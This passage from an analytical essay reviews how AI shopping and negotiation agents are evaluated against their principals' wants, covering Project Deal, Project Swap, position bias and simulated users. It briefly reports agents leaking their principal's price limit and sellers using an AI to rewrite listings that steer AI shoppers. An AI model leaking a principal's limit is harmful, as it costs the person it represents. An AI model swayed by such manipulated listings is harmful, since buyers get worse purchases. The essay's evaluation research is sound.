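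The shops' slogans quickly became similar and drifted toward ethical and hype themes. The ethical and hype customers make up half of all customers, but they account for about three-quarters of the response to slogans when each type is weighted by its sensitivity. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this influence, but they also take the convergence as evidence that language models imitate one another and fail to find a niche. The customer mix is a simpler explanation, since a shop gains almost nothing from a distinctive slogan. Zheng and colleagues tested only this mix, which they list as a limitation. Rerunning the shops with customers who would pay extra for quality would show whether the models can find a niche when they have a reason to.

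### Wants that the agent doesn't hear about

Many negotiation tests, such as AgenticPay, give the agent the principal's full list of values. Real instructions leave a lot out, and some newer tests try to reflect that. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tells its shopping agent that the customer may have unstated preferences, such as a color or a price limit, that still count toward its score. The agent has to decide when a question is worth interrupting her for. This is closer to real shopping, though the experimenter still has the complete list of her preferences.

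Principals may also describe what they want in words that leave the right choice unclear. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) gave shopping agents values such as frugality or universalism. The values changed what the agents bought, but the agents often relied on loose substitutes for them, such as treating a brand's durability as a sign of universalism. They also tended to stop searching once they found something they could justify, for example by reasoning that organic milk is innovative. A numerical script avoids this vagueness, so a test that uses one can't show how an agent would handle it.

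### What sensitivity analysis can repair

An experimenter who isn't sure of a number can recalculate the results with other plausible values. This method, called sensitivity analysis, works well when the form of the score is right and only the numbers are in doubt. For the desk, she could report that the cheaper agent is better for anyone who loses less than $1.25 a day by waiting, which is more useful to a shopper than a single ranking based on someone else's patience. Liu and colleagues did this kind of analysis when they rescored the AgenticPay contracts and found Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Gemini.

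Some comparisons come out the same under any choice of weights. If a third agent had paid $95 for the desk with delivery in 10 days, its deal would be worse than the faster agent's for anyone who prefers to pay less and wait less. Reporting such results separately would also fit Bernheim and Rangel's approach, because the results hold even for a principal who can't say what a day is worth.

Recalculating the scores of old deals doesn't always work, though, because an agent told that each day's delay costs $2 might have paid for faster delivery instead of making the $80 deal. If the agent knew the original number, the experimenter has to run the test again with the new one. She also has to decide which values are plausible. If a day's delay could cost anything from nothing to $10, she may learn only that either ranking is possible. She would need evidence from actual shoppers to narrow the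 range.

Changing the weights can't fix a formula that has the wrong form. Suppose the principal starts a new job in five days and won't need the desk after that. A desk that arrives in 10 days is useless to her and leaves her $80 poorer, but with a delay penalty of $1 or $2 a day, the formula still gives a gain of $30 or $20. Varying the weights also can't reveal a preference that nobody wrote down. An experimenter could try every possible weight on price and delivery without discovering that the buyer who already owned a bike didn't need another one.

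## How well do agents' choices match what real people want?

A real buyer could have mentioned the bike she already owned. Some researchers therefore recruit real people, let agents choose for them, and compare the agents' choices with the people's own. These researchers don't have to invent the principal's tastes, but they still have to decide how to measure how well the choices match.

### Pairs, matches and dollars

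One measure compares two rankings. Suppose a reader ranks 10 books, and her agent ranks the same 10 without seeing her list. Ten books make 45 pairs, and the measure is the share of pairs that she and the agent put in the same order. An agent that ranked the books at random would agree with her on 50% of pairs, on average. Researchers often convert this share to Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for random ones:

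tau = share of pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

If there are no ties, agreement on 61% of pairs gives a tau of 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22.

Agreement on pairs can mislead when the reader will get only one book. An agent that put her favorite last but ranked the other nine perfectly would agree with her on 36 of the 45 pairs, or 80%. An agent that put her favorite first and ordered the rest at random would average only 27 pairs, or 60%, even though it would pick the right book for her.

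Another measure is how often the agent's choice matches one the principal made but the agent hasn't seen. Both choose from the same options, and the researcher counts how often they agree. Random guessing scores 50% with two options and 12.5% with eight. The highest possible score may be well below 100%, because people don't always make the same choice. Suppose that each day a buyer has an 80% chance of picking the red bike over the blue one, whatever she picked before. An agent that always picks red will match her 80% of the time, and no agent can do better. Her own choices on two different days would match only 68% of the time.

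Neither measure accounts for how much a mistake costs the buyer. Suppose two agents each make ten purchases. One picks the second-best bike five times, each worth $1 less to the buyer than the best one, so it matches her choice 50% of the time and loses her $5. The other makes a single mistake, a bike that is too small and worth $60 less to her than the right one, so it matches her choice 90% of the time but loses her $60.

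Value lost, the gap in value between the best available option and the one the agent chose, is therefore the measure that matters most to the principal, but it is also the hardest to obtain. A ranking doesn't show whether first and second place are nearly tied, and asking people for dollar values has the problems that Lichtenstein and Slovic found. Most studies with real people use rankings or matches instead.

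### Project Swap: trading books after a short chat

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Claude-powered agents then pitched, haggled and swapped on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy. Barter suits a test of whether agents match people's preferences, because an agent can't make up for the wrong book by getting it at a low price.

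Each participant also ranked 10 books so that the researchers could score how well the agent represented them. The agents' rankings matched their principals' on 61% of pairs, which Anthropic calls "surprisingly good for such a short conversation". That is about 27 of the 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. The agents had learned something about their principals' preferences, but they still got about two pairs in five wrong.

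The 61% doesn't measure how serious those mistakes were. Mixing up two books in the middle of a reader's list would matter little, but confusing her first choice with her last would matter much more. The ranking is also only a forecast of what she will enjoy, at least for books she hasn't read.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals. A researcher might separate the effects of missing information and poor trading by comparing the actual trades with two benchmarks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible swaps based on everyone's true rankings would give people their 2nd choice on average, and the best swaps based on the agents' beliefs would give them their 4th. If the actual trades gave them an average rank of 4.5, missing information would account for 2 of the 2.5 places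 lost, and poor trading for the other half place.

A split like this depends on how much the agents know about anyone's tastes. If they knew nothing, even excellent trading would do no better than random swaps, so the measured loss from poor trading would be zero. Trading skill could therefore matter more once agents understand their principals better.

The researchers also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This fits with Project Deal, where Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. Liang and Xu found that prompted patience largely determined how agents split the surplus. This seems to conflict with the other two results, but their prompts stated patience as an exact number, which is much more precise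 than "negotiate hard".

A better model or a better bargaining instruction cannot supply a fact that the principal never mentioned. If missing information is the main problem, it is more useful to ask how people can tell an agent what they want.

### Describing preferences or showing them

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of doing this. A principal can describe her preferences in writing, or she can let the agent see choices she has already made. Their subjects were US adults whom they recruited online between February and April 2026. Each choice was between two lotteries, meaning sets of possible payments with known probabilities. The main steps were:

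1. The subject chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs.
2. She wrote instructions for an agent that would later choose for her. She could look back at her choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the task.
3. She decided whether the agent acting for her should get her past choices or her instructions.
4. She made her own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare them with the agents' choices.

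Each subject's bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, made either by her or by an agent, so careless instructions could cost her money. Subjects earned $12 on average, including $5 for finishing.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often they picked the same lottery as the subject in the new pairs.

| What the agent received | Match with the subject's own choices |
|---|---|
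| All 13 past choices | 74% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Two past choices | About the same as written instructions |
| Instructions written by an AI | About the same as all 13 choices |

The gap between 74% and 71% is statistically significant but small, at less than half a question out of 13. Two of the 13 pairs were easy, because one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average. An agent that got those two right and guessed the rest would match a sensible subject about 58% of the time, so 58% is a better baseline than 50% for both figures.

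The result for AI-written instructions suggests that the subjects' preferences could be put into words, but that many subjects struggled to do so. The gap between the two methods shrank almost to zero as subjects' instructions came closer in meaning to the AI's.

Some preferences are especially hard to describe. Suppose a subject can have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. Write *u*(30) and *u*(45) for how much she values each amount, and count getting nothing as zero. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, she takes the certain $30 if:

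*u*(30) > 0.8 × *u*(45)

Now divide both probabilities by four, so that she chooses between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. She should take the first if:

0.25 × *u*(30) > 0.20 × *u*(45)

This is the same condition with both sides divided by four, so her choice shouldn't change. Yet people often take the certain $30 in the first case and the chance of $45 in the second. Economists call this the common ratio effect, one of a family of patterns named after Maurice Allais. If such a person writes "I prefer to play it safe", her agent will choose correctly in the first case and wrongly in the second. Ellis and Huang found that agents were worse at predicting the choices of subjects who often showed these patterns, particularly from written instructions.

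The better method also varied from person to person. Past choices gave better predictions for about half of the subjects, instructions for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. Most subjects delegated to the agent they thought would do better, but they greatly overestimated the difference and were often wrong about which agent was better. The share who picked the better agent was not significantly above 50%. Letting users choose how to express their preferences may therefore not help them much unless the service also tests which method works for them.

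When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar. However, when a subject's instructions pointed to one lottery and her past choices to the other, Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. Two agents with the same information about a person could thus choose differently for her, and it isn't obvious which would be right, because her instructions may describe how she wishes she chose.

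The design probably favored past choices. The new lotteries were close variants of the old ones, some with the same odds and ten times the stakes, so an agent could do well by repeating the subject's earlier answer. That can't be the whole explanation, since two past choices were enough to match the written instructions. But an agent would learn much less about which bike to buy from a shopper's past orders of printer paper, and a written sentence might help more in that case.

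Ellis and Huang analysed 267 of the 296 people who finished, and the exclusions could have pushed the result either way. They left out six people whose instructions were useless, such as "select A", which made the written method look better. They also left out 23 who had pasted text into their instructions. Some of those 23 may have had a chatbot write for them, which could have improved their instructions, judging by the results for AI-written ones.

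### How instructions affect the price

People who are bad at writing instructions may also pay more. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for buyers' and sellers' agents, which then negotiated for them. The researchers compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting.

In the summary of a talk about the experiment, Imas reports that the agents' outcomes were, if anything, more spread out than those of human negotiators, although one might expect similar software to reach similar deals. The principals' gender and personality helped explain who did well, even though the agents weren't told about either. Some of these differences were the reverse of those between human negotiators. The information must have reached the agents through their instructions, since they had nothing else from their principals.

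Imas and colleagues define "machine fluency" as the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what you want. They found that it varied a lot between people and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. Suppose two buyers both value a bike at $100. One tells her agent to "get a fair price", and the other tells hers to open at $50 and go above $70 only if the seller is about to walk away. If the agents pay $80 and $65, the first buyer is $15 worse off than the second, even though the same model bargained for both.

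But a worse price doesn't always mean a worse match with what the person wanted. The first buyer may have known the seller and wanted to be generous, in which case her agent did what she asked. We can't tell from price differences alone whether people wanted different things or wanted the same thing and some described it badly. Ellis and Huang could tell because they also observed what each subject chose for herself.

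These findings are compatible with the small effect of instructions in Anthropic's trials. Anthropic tested whether changing the bargaining instructions affected the result, whereas Imas and colleagues let people write everything their agents were told. People could include opening offers and limits, which probably affect a price more than a request to be friendly or tough.

### What agents buy when the request stays the same

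Two people who write identical instructions may get different products. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* using a mock online shop. The shop showed an agent eight products in two rows of four, with all the relevant information on one page, and the agent had to pick one that would work well for "a typical person". The researchers tested eight product categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines, and shuffled the products' positions between trials.

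Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit model in 45% of the trials with fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%. Agents never bought some staplers. Nobody had told the agents what the customer liked, so there was no correct answer. But these percentages limit how well the agents could have served a particular customer. Claude bought her favorite watch 45% of the time if it was the Fitbit, and at most 55% of the time if it was another watch.

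Part of the variation came from where each product appeared on the page. To measure this, the researchers also varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels at random, and fitted a standard statistical model of choice to the results. In that model, if two products are identical except that one is in the top row and the other is directly below it:

chance of choosing the top one ÷ chance of choosing the bottom one = *e*^β

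Here β is the estimated effect of being in the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 1.224, so Claude was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in that row. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model also favored different columns. The next table uses the published estimates to calculate how often the models would choose among eight identical products. An unbiased agent would choose each one 12.5% of the time.

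| Model | Most favored position | Chance of choosing it | Least favored position | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce its effect. The effect also persisted when they received the products as a plain list of data with no images, so it wasn't simply due to how they read a web page. The agents also avoided products marked as sponsored and favored those marked "Overall Pick". Sellers could exploit such tendencies. When another AI agent rewrote one product's description to attract AI shoppers, the product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments.

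When products are identical, an agent's preference for the top row costs the customer nothing. Allouah and colleagues also tested mistakes with a known cost by making one of several otherwise identical listings cheaper. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper listing more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. On a $100 product, those failure rates would cost the customer an average of about 63 cents and 25 cents. An agent that missed a 10% discount just 7% of the time would cost her more, an average of 70 cents. The agents made far fewer mistakes when the discount was 10%, so the raw failure rates make them look worse than they were.

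### Nudges, and a comparison with people

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of cues in an experiment called ABxLab. An agent opened two product pages in a simulated shop and put one product in the cart. Both products were in the same category and had similar ratings and prices. In some trials, the researchers added a line below one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that it was an expert's top pick. In the main experiment, they gave the agents no information about the customer's preferences.

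The researchers ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models. Ten were from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5. The others were DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They also had 30 people make 50 choices each. Among the people, viewing order changed a product's chance of being chosen by about 4 percentage points, ratings by 5, price by 9.4 and the added lines by 9.9. Among the agents, the effects of such cues reached more than 90 points.

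Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are "strongly biased choosers", but a large effect on their choices isn't always a sign of a mistake. An agent that always buys the cheaper of two equally good products is doing its job, although it would show the largest possible response to price. Some of the added lines described real benefits or drawbacks, such as free shipping, a free second item or a ban on returns. The clearest evidence of bias is a change caused by viewing order, which carries no information about the product.

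The 30 people may also have differed in their tastes, with some caring a lot about price and others about something else, and these differences would partly cancel out in the average. Repeated runs of one model are more like the same shopper choosing again and again, so the model's tastes don't cancel out. An effect ten times as large therefore doesn't mean the agent is ten times as easy to influence as any particular person.

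However, the uniformity is itself a problem for principals. A model that strongly favors highly rated products will suit customers who share that preference but disappoint those who would accept a lower rating to save money.

The exact figures in both studies apply to models from 2025 or earlier and may not hold for later ones. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top one, and its purchases shifted substantially. A customer who was happy with her agent's choices could have started getting different products for the same request.

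### When the request is clear

A clear request may not solve the problem, because several products usually meet a real request. Allouah and colleagues found that the newest models they tested made almost no mistakes when asked for a particular color or brand, or for something within a budget, but only one product on the page met the requirement in each of those tests.

Suppose a buyer asks for a blue bike under $300, and two bikes on the page qualify. She would prefer the lighter one but doesn't think to say so. If the lighter bike is in the bottom row, directly below the other, and Claude Sonnet 4 has no other reason to prefer either, the estimates above imply that it will buy the heavier bike about 77% of the time. That purchase follows her instructions perfectly, so the model would score full marks on a test that checks only color and budget.

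More detailed instructions help, but only with the features they cover. When Allouah and colleagues told agents that the customer was price-sensitive, the agents gave more weight to price, but position still had a significant effect on what they bought. To cover everything, the buyer would have to list every feature she cares about and explain how to trade them off, which would defeat much of the purpose of delegating.

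An evaluator can detect part of this problem without knowing the buyer's preferences. The evaluator can send the same request several times, shuffle the listings each time, and see whether the purchase changes. If the buyer has one favorite and the agent buys two different bikes, at least one of the purchases was wrong. But an agent that buys the same bike every time may still be buying the wrong one.

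## Can people tell whether their agent did well?

An evaluator could skip the rankings and repeated searches and ask the buyer whether she is happy with what her agent did. Her answer has an advantage over a scripted score because it comes from the person the agent was supposed to serve, but she can only judge what she sees.

Suppose her agent buys the bike for $75. The bike is worth $100 to her, so she is pleased. She doesn't know that the seller would have accepted $60, or that someone else would have sold her an identical bike for $50. If the agent had paid $90, she would still think she had got a bargain. She usually can't work out her surplus share, because she doesn't know the maximum.

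Some mistakes even produce the deal the principal expected. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) ran negotiations in which a scripted counterpart exploits whatever the agent gives away. A careful rule-based agent averaged 70% of the gain a faithful agent could have achieved. When Liu added one sentence revealing the principal's limit and kept the strategy the same, every deal closed at that limit and the gain fell to zero. A seller whose agent made this mistake would learn that her bike sold for $60, the lowest price she had said she would take, and might think the agent had done its job.

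Liu notes that today's LLM counterparts often fail to exploit a limit they know, so the cost would usually be smaller. But revealing the limit is common. Across 17 open-weight models, including versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss, agents did so in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

### Content with a deal that could be better

People can also be fairly satisfied with a deal they would gladly exchange for another. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs, without agents. Some pairs kept the deal they reached. For the others, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both sides accepted it.

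Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). The revisions added terms that the pairs had rarely discussed, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. They almost never changed the price.

People who kept their first deal rated their satisfaction at 4.90 out of 7, compared with 5.64 for those who received a proposed revision. Because the proposals were assigned at random, most of the first group's deals could probably have been improved too. An evaluator who saw only the 4.90 could not have known that. Better terms may not explain the whole 0.74-point difference. The first group had no interview, and Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that the extra attention, or the framing of the proposal as a "win-win", may have raised the second group's ratings.

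### Project Deal

Project Deal compared what agents achieved with what their principals thought of it, using goods that people owned. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. They would get the money afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agents earned and minus what their agents spent.

Claude interviewed each person for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging platform, without consulting anyone.

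The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one run would lead to a real exchange of goods, and participants didn't know which. The real run was one of the two all-Opus markets, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

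Before revealing which run was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs and asked them to rate the deals. The table shows how people did with Opus compared with Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
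| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Ratings of fairness were nearly identical, at 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's on a 7-point scale.

A difference of about $2.50 is one-eighth of the average price of $20.05. The price estimates come from comparing sales of the same item in different runs, so they don't simply reflect Opus agents having better things to sell. They may still be too high, because agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities. Anthropic reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45 difference for the same item, so part of it probably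 comes from differences in what the two groups bought.

One sale shows how hard it can be for a principal to notice a loss. A participant wanted a bike, and a colleague was selling a broken folding one. When Opus represented the seller, the asking price was about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. The buyer could easily have taken the $10 reduction for good haggling. In another run, when Haiku represented the seller, the same buyer got the same bike for $38.

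Asking for tough bargaining made little difference. Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for that, the difference was about $1 and no longer distinguishable from chance. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference easily explained by chance.

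The agents did follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an "exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent talked about drought and dust storms while trying to sell a toy dog. A principal can easily check a transcript for the tone she requested, but if she asked for a hard bargainer, she may take the tough tone as evidence that she got a good price.

### Did people really not notice?

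Anthropic concludes that participants with weaker models "didn't notice their disadvantage", but the survey is weak evidence for this. Liu cites the conclusion as a reason to score agents on objective measures.

Participants ranked their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. In the two mixed markets, 28 of them had Opus once and Haiku once, and 17 of the 28 ranked their Opus run higher. If people were equally likely to prefer either run, the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be:

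2 × (chance of 17 or more out of 28) = 2 × 0.172 = 0.345

A 17–11 split is compatible with either no preference or a strong preference for Opus. The observed share preferring Opus is 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 78%. The result would have been statistically significant at the 5% level only if at least 20 of the 28 people had preferred Opus. Even if 70% of such people really preferred their Opus run, a sample of 28 would include 20 or more who did only about half the time.

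The satisfaction ratings have the same problem. Opus's estimated advantage was 0.22 points, but the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to +0.7. The upper end is almost as large as the effect Yang and Nyarko found when they offered people better deals.

The fairness ratings may be weaker evidence than the two close averages suggest. The scale ran from 1 for "unfair to one party" to 7 for "unfair to the other", with 4 in the middle. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, Opus's high prices as a seller would push ratings toward one end and its low prices as a buyer would push them toward the other, so its advantage could cancel out in the average.

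Judging whether a deal was fair is also different from judging how well the agent served its principal. Someone who paid $80 for a bike worth $100 to her and $60 to the seller would be right to call the deal fair, even if a better agent would have paid $65.

Participants may also have noticed the prices but cared more about something else. They ranked whole sets of deals, so a person might put her Haiku run first because it found her a book she had wanted for years, even if she paid $3 too much for it. That agent would have served her better, although a score based only on prices would rank it lower.

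The money at stake was modest. In the real run, 69 people made 186 deals, or about 5.4 each, counting both sides. At $2.50 a deal, having the weaker model would have cost a person around $13, plus whatever they would have gained from the two deals it failed to make. Anthropic had promised participants $100 for taking part, and they were trading with colleagues. One of them told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", so he might not have minded paying more.

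No one received the goods from a Haiku deal, because the real run used only Opus. Participants didn't know that when they answered, so they had a reason to take all four sets of results seriously. But they were judging goods they hadn't received yet.

Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. All 61 reached the ranking questions, so the later dropouts would mainly affect the other answers. Ratings would be too favorable if less satisfied people were more likely to quit. The participants were volunteers at the company that makes Claude, and they may have been more patient with its mistakes than ordinary customers.

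The survey made the difference easier to notice in one way, because participants could compare four outcomes side by side, whereas a customer normally sees one. Anthropic's worry that people with weaker agents "might not realize they're worse off" is therefore plausible, though the pilot doesn't establish it. A better test would ask more people directly which run got them better prices.

The sales records revealed a price gap that the survey didn't. They covered 782 sales, many of them of the same items, which made a difference of a few dollars detectable. An evaluator who had relied on a satisfaction survey of this size would probably have concluded that the two models served people equally well.

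### Preferring an advisor to a delegate

People may also prefer a kind of help that earns them less. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with chips of several colors, and how much each color was worth to a player was partly private. On each turn, one player could propose a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided whether to accept.

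Everyone played three games, each with access to a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- an Advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept or change
- a Coach commented on a move the player had drafted
- a Delegate moved for the player, who couldn't change or veto its choice

Players decided on each turn whether to use the help. The table shows each group's total gain as a share of the maximum it could have achieved, and which kind of help players said they would choose if they played again. The figure for no AI comes from an earlier experiment with 216 other people.

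| Kind of help | Group's share of maximum surplus | Players who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21% |
| Advisor | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

Groups gained most with the Delegate, but more than twice as many people wanted the Advisor than the Delegate. The Delegate's advantage over no AI is uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after correcting for the three kinds of help tested.

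Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what people did with the AI's suggestions. The same model powered all three kinds of help, but players with the Advisor changed 29% of the offers they requested from it, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Players with the Coach usually kept their original offer. Slow responses may also have contributed, because the model took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn, leaving players less time to consider its advice.

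The preference for the Advisor doesn't prove that people misjudged their results. They had no easy way to learn that the Delegate was better, because the instructions didn't mention how well the AI played and each person tried each kind of help in only one game. Results also varied a lot between games, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. With that much variation, a group would do better in its Delegate game than in its Advisor game only about 60% of the time, so even someone who tracked the scores carefully could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

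Some people may also have been willing to give up some money for control. One player who chose the Advisor explained, "I also like that I still have full control." Wanting control is reasonable in a game with small payouts. An evaluator who treated her choice as a mistake would be assuming she cared only about money.

#### Gains that go to someone else

Zhu and colleagues also report that Delegates raised the surplus of unassisted counterparts by 21.6%. These counterparts, who played in Delegate games but made all of their own offers, earned an average of 21.8% of the group's maximum, compared with 17.9% for players in the earlier experiment without AI. Players who let the Delegate make offers earned 20.1%, slightly less than the unassisted counterparts.

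The 21.6% estimate is shaky, with a p-value of 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after. Players also chose whether to use the Delegate, so those who didn't may have been better bargainers. Zhu and colleagues raise this possibility. They also point out that unassisted players in Advisor games showed no similar benefit, although the groups accepted about as many AI-assisted offers in those games.

If the effect is real, it is good for the group but complicates the score for any one principal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delegate earns its principal an extra $1 and each of the other two players an extra $2. A group score would credit the delegate with $5, although its principal gained only $1. If all three players delegated, each would gain $5, but $4 of that would come from the other players' delegates.

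Access to the Delegate raised the group's total by 8.4 percentage points, which is only 2.8 points per player on average. Those 2.8 points combine the effect of a player's own Delegate with the effects of the other players' Delegates, because all three players in a group always had access to the same kind of help. To measure how well a Delegate served its own principal, an experimenter would have to give one randomly chosen player access and compare her gain with that of similar players without access, while keeping the other players' help the same.

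### When a rating is useful

A principal's satisfaction is good evidence about things she can observe, such as whether she likes what the agent bought. The man whose agent bought him a duplicate of his own snowboard could have identified the problem at once, although a formula based on scripted values would have counted the purchase as a gain. Anthropic surveyed participants before they exchanged their goods, so the answers could reveal disappointment with the choice of a book but not with the book itself. A better test of regret would be to ask people a month later, after they have used the items, whether they would undo the trade.

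People can also say whether an agent saved them effort. In Project Deal, 46% said they would be willing to pay for a similar service. That suggests they found it convenient or fun, though they didn't have to commit any money when they said so. It doesn't show that they got good prices, since a person might pay $5 to avoid an afternoon of haggling even if the agent overpaid by $3.

A principal's satisfaction is poor evidence that she got a good price if she doesn't know what else was available. If her agent bought a bike for $75 and an evaluator tells her that another seller was offering the same bike for $50, her rating of the purchase will probably fall. But the evaluator already knew that she paid $25 more than she had to. Her new rating instead helps the evaluator judge whether the $25 mattered to her. If the cheaper bike was an hour's drive away, she may still be glad that her agent bought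 the one around the corner.

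## Do simulated customers behave like real ones?

Recruiting people to judge every new agent is slow and expensive, so many tests use a simulated user, a language model that plays a human customer. The simulated user states the request, answers the agent's questions, and reacts to the agent's mistakes. In some tests it also rates the result.

An error in either job can change an agent's score. A person might write only "need a bike for work", and her agent would have to find out her budget, her height and whether she already owns a bike. A simulated buyer that gives all of this in its first message makes the task easier. If it then calls every purchase "perfect", its ratings won't distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

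Some errors shift every agent's score by the same amount, while others change which agent looks best. Suppose Agent A asks careful questions and Agent B starts shopping at once.

| Who plays the customer | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 50% |
| A simulator that is easy on both agents | 75% | 65% |
| A simulator that reveals everything at the start | 70% | 75% |

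A firm that used the easy simulator would still pick the better agent but would overestimate how well it performs, whereas the simulator that reveals everything would lead the firm to pick the worse agent.

### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with real ones on τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. Its 165 tasks involve flight bookings and online orders, and the agent has to follow the company's policies. Normally a language model plays the customer. The researchers gave the tasks to 451 adults in the US, with three people attempting each task, and then had 31 language models play the customer. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

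The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones.

The simulated customers were more cooperative than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave a bare name and ZIP code and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the details and finished in three. People also lost patience ("This is ridiculous"), while simulated customers more often suggested trying something else.

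### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues summarise these differences in a User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100. Four of them compare how often simulated and real customers do certain things, using this formula:

similarity = 100 × 2 × the smaller figure ÷ (simulated figure + human figure)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, so their politeness similarity score is 100 × (2 × 15.3) ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Of the other two scores, one compares the agent's success rates and the other compares the customers' ratings. The table shows the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1. The figures for people come from comparing separate groups of participants, and they fall short of 100 because people also differ from one another.

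| Part of the index | What it covers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Doubts, questions and pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success | Success rates at each level of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
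| Ratings | Answers to a survey about the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Communication style accounts for over 40% of DeepSeek's shortfall. On the agent's success, DeepSeek was almost as close to people as one group of people was to another. So a low index doesn't always mean a poor estimate of how often an agent succeeds. GPT-3.5-turbo has a higher index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62.1 against 60.3, but its estimates of the agent's success rate were off by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 8 for Claude. Claude is the better choice of the two for an evaluator who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds.

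Newer models weren't reliably better at playing customers either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

### Ratings and automatic rewards

Simulated users were also more generous raters than real ones. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, its scores were higher by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% of the scale for how human-like the agent seemed. It was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

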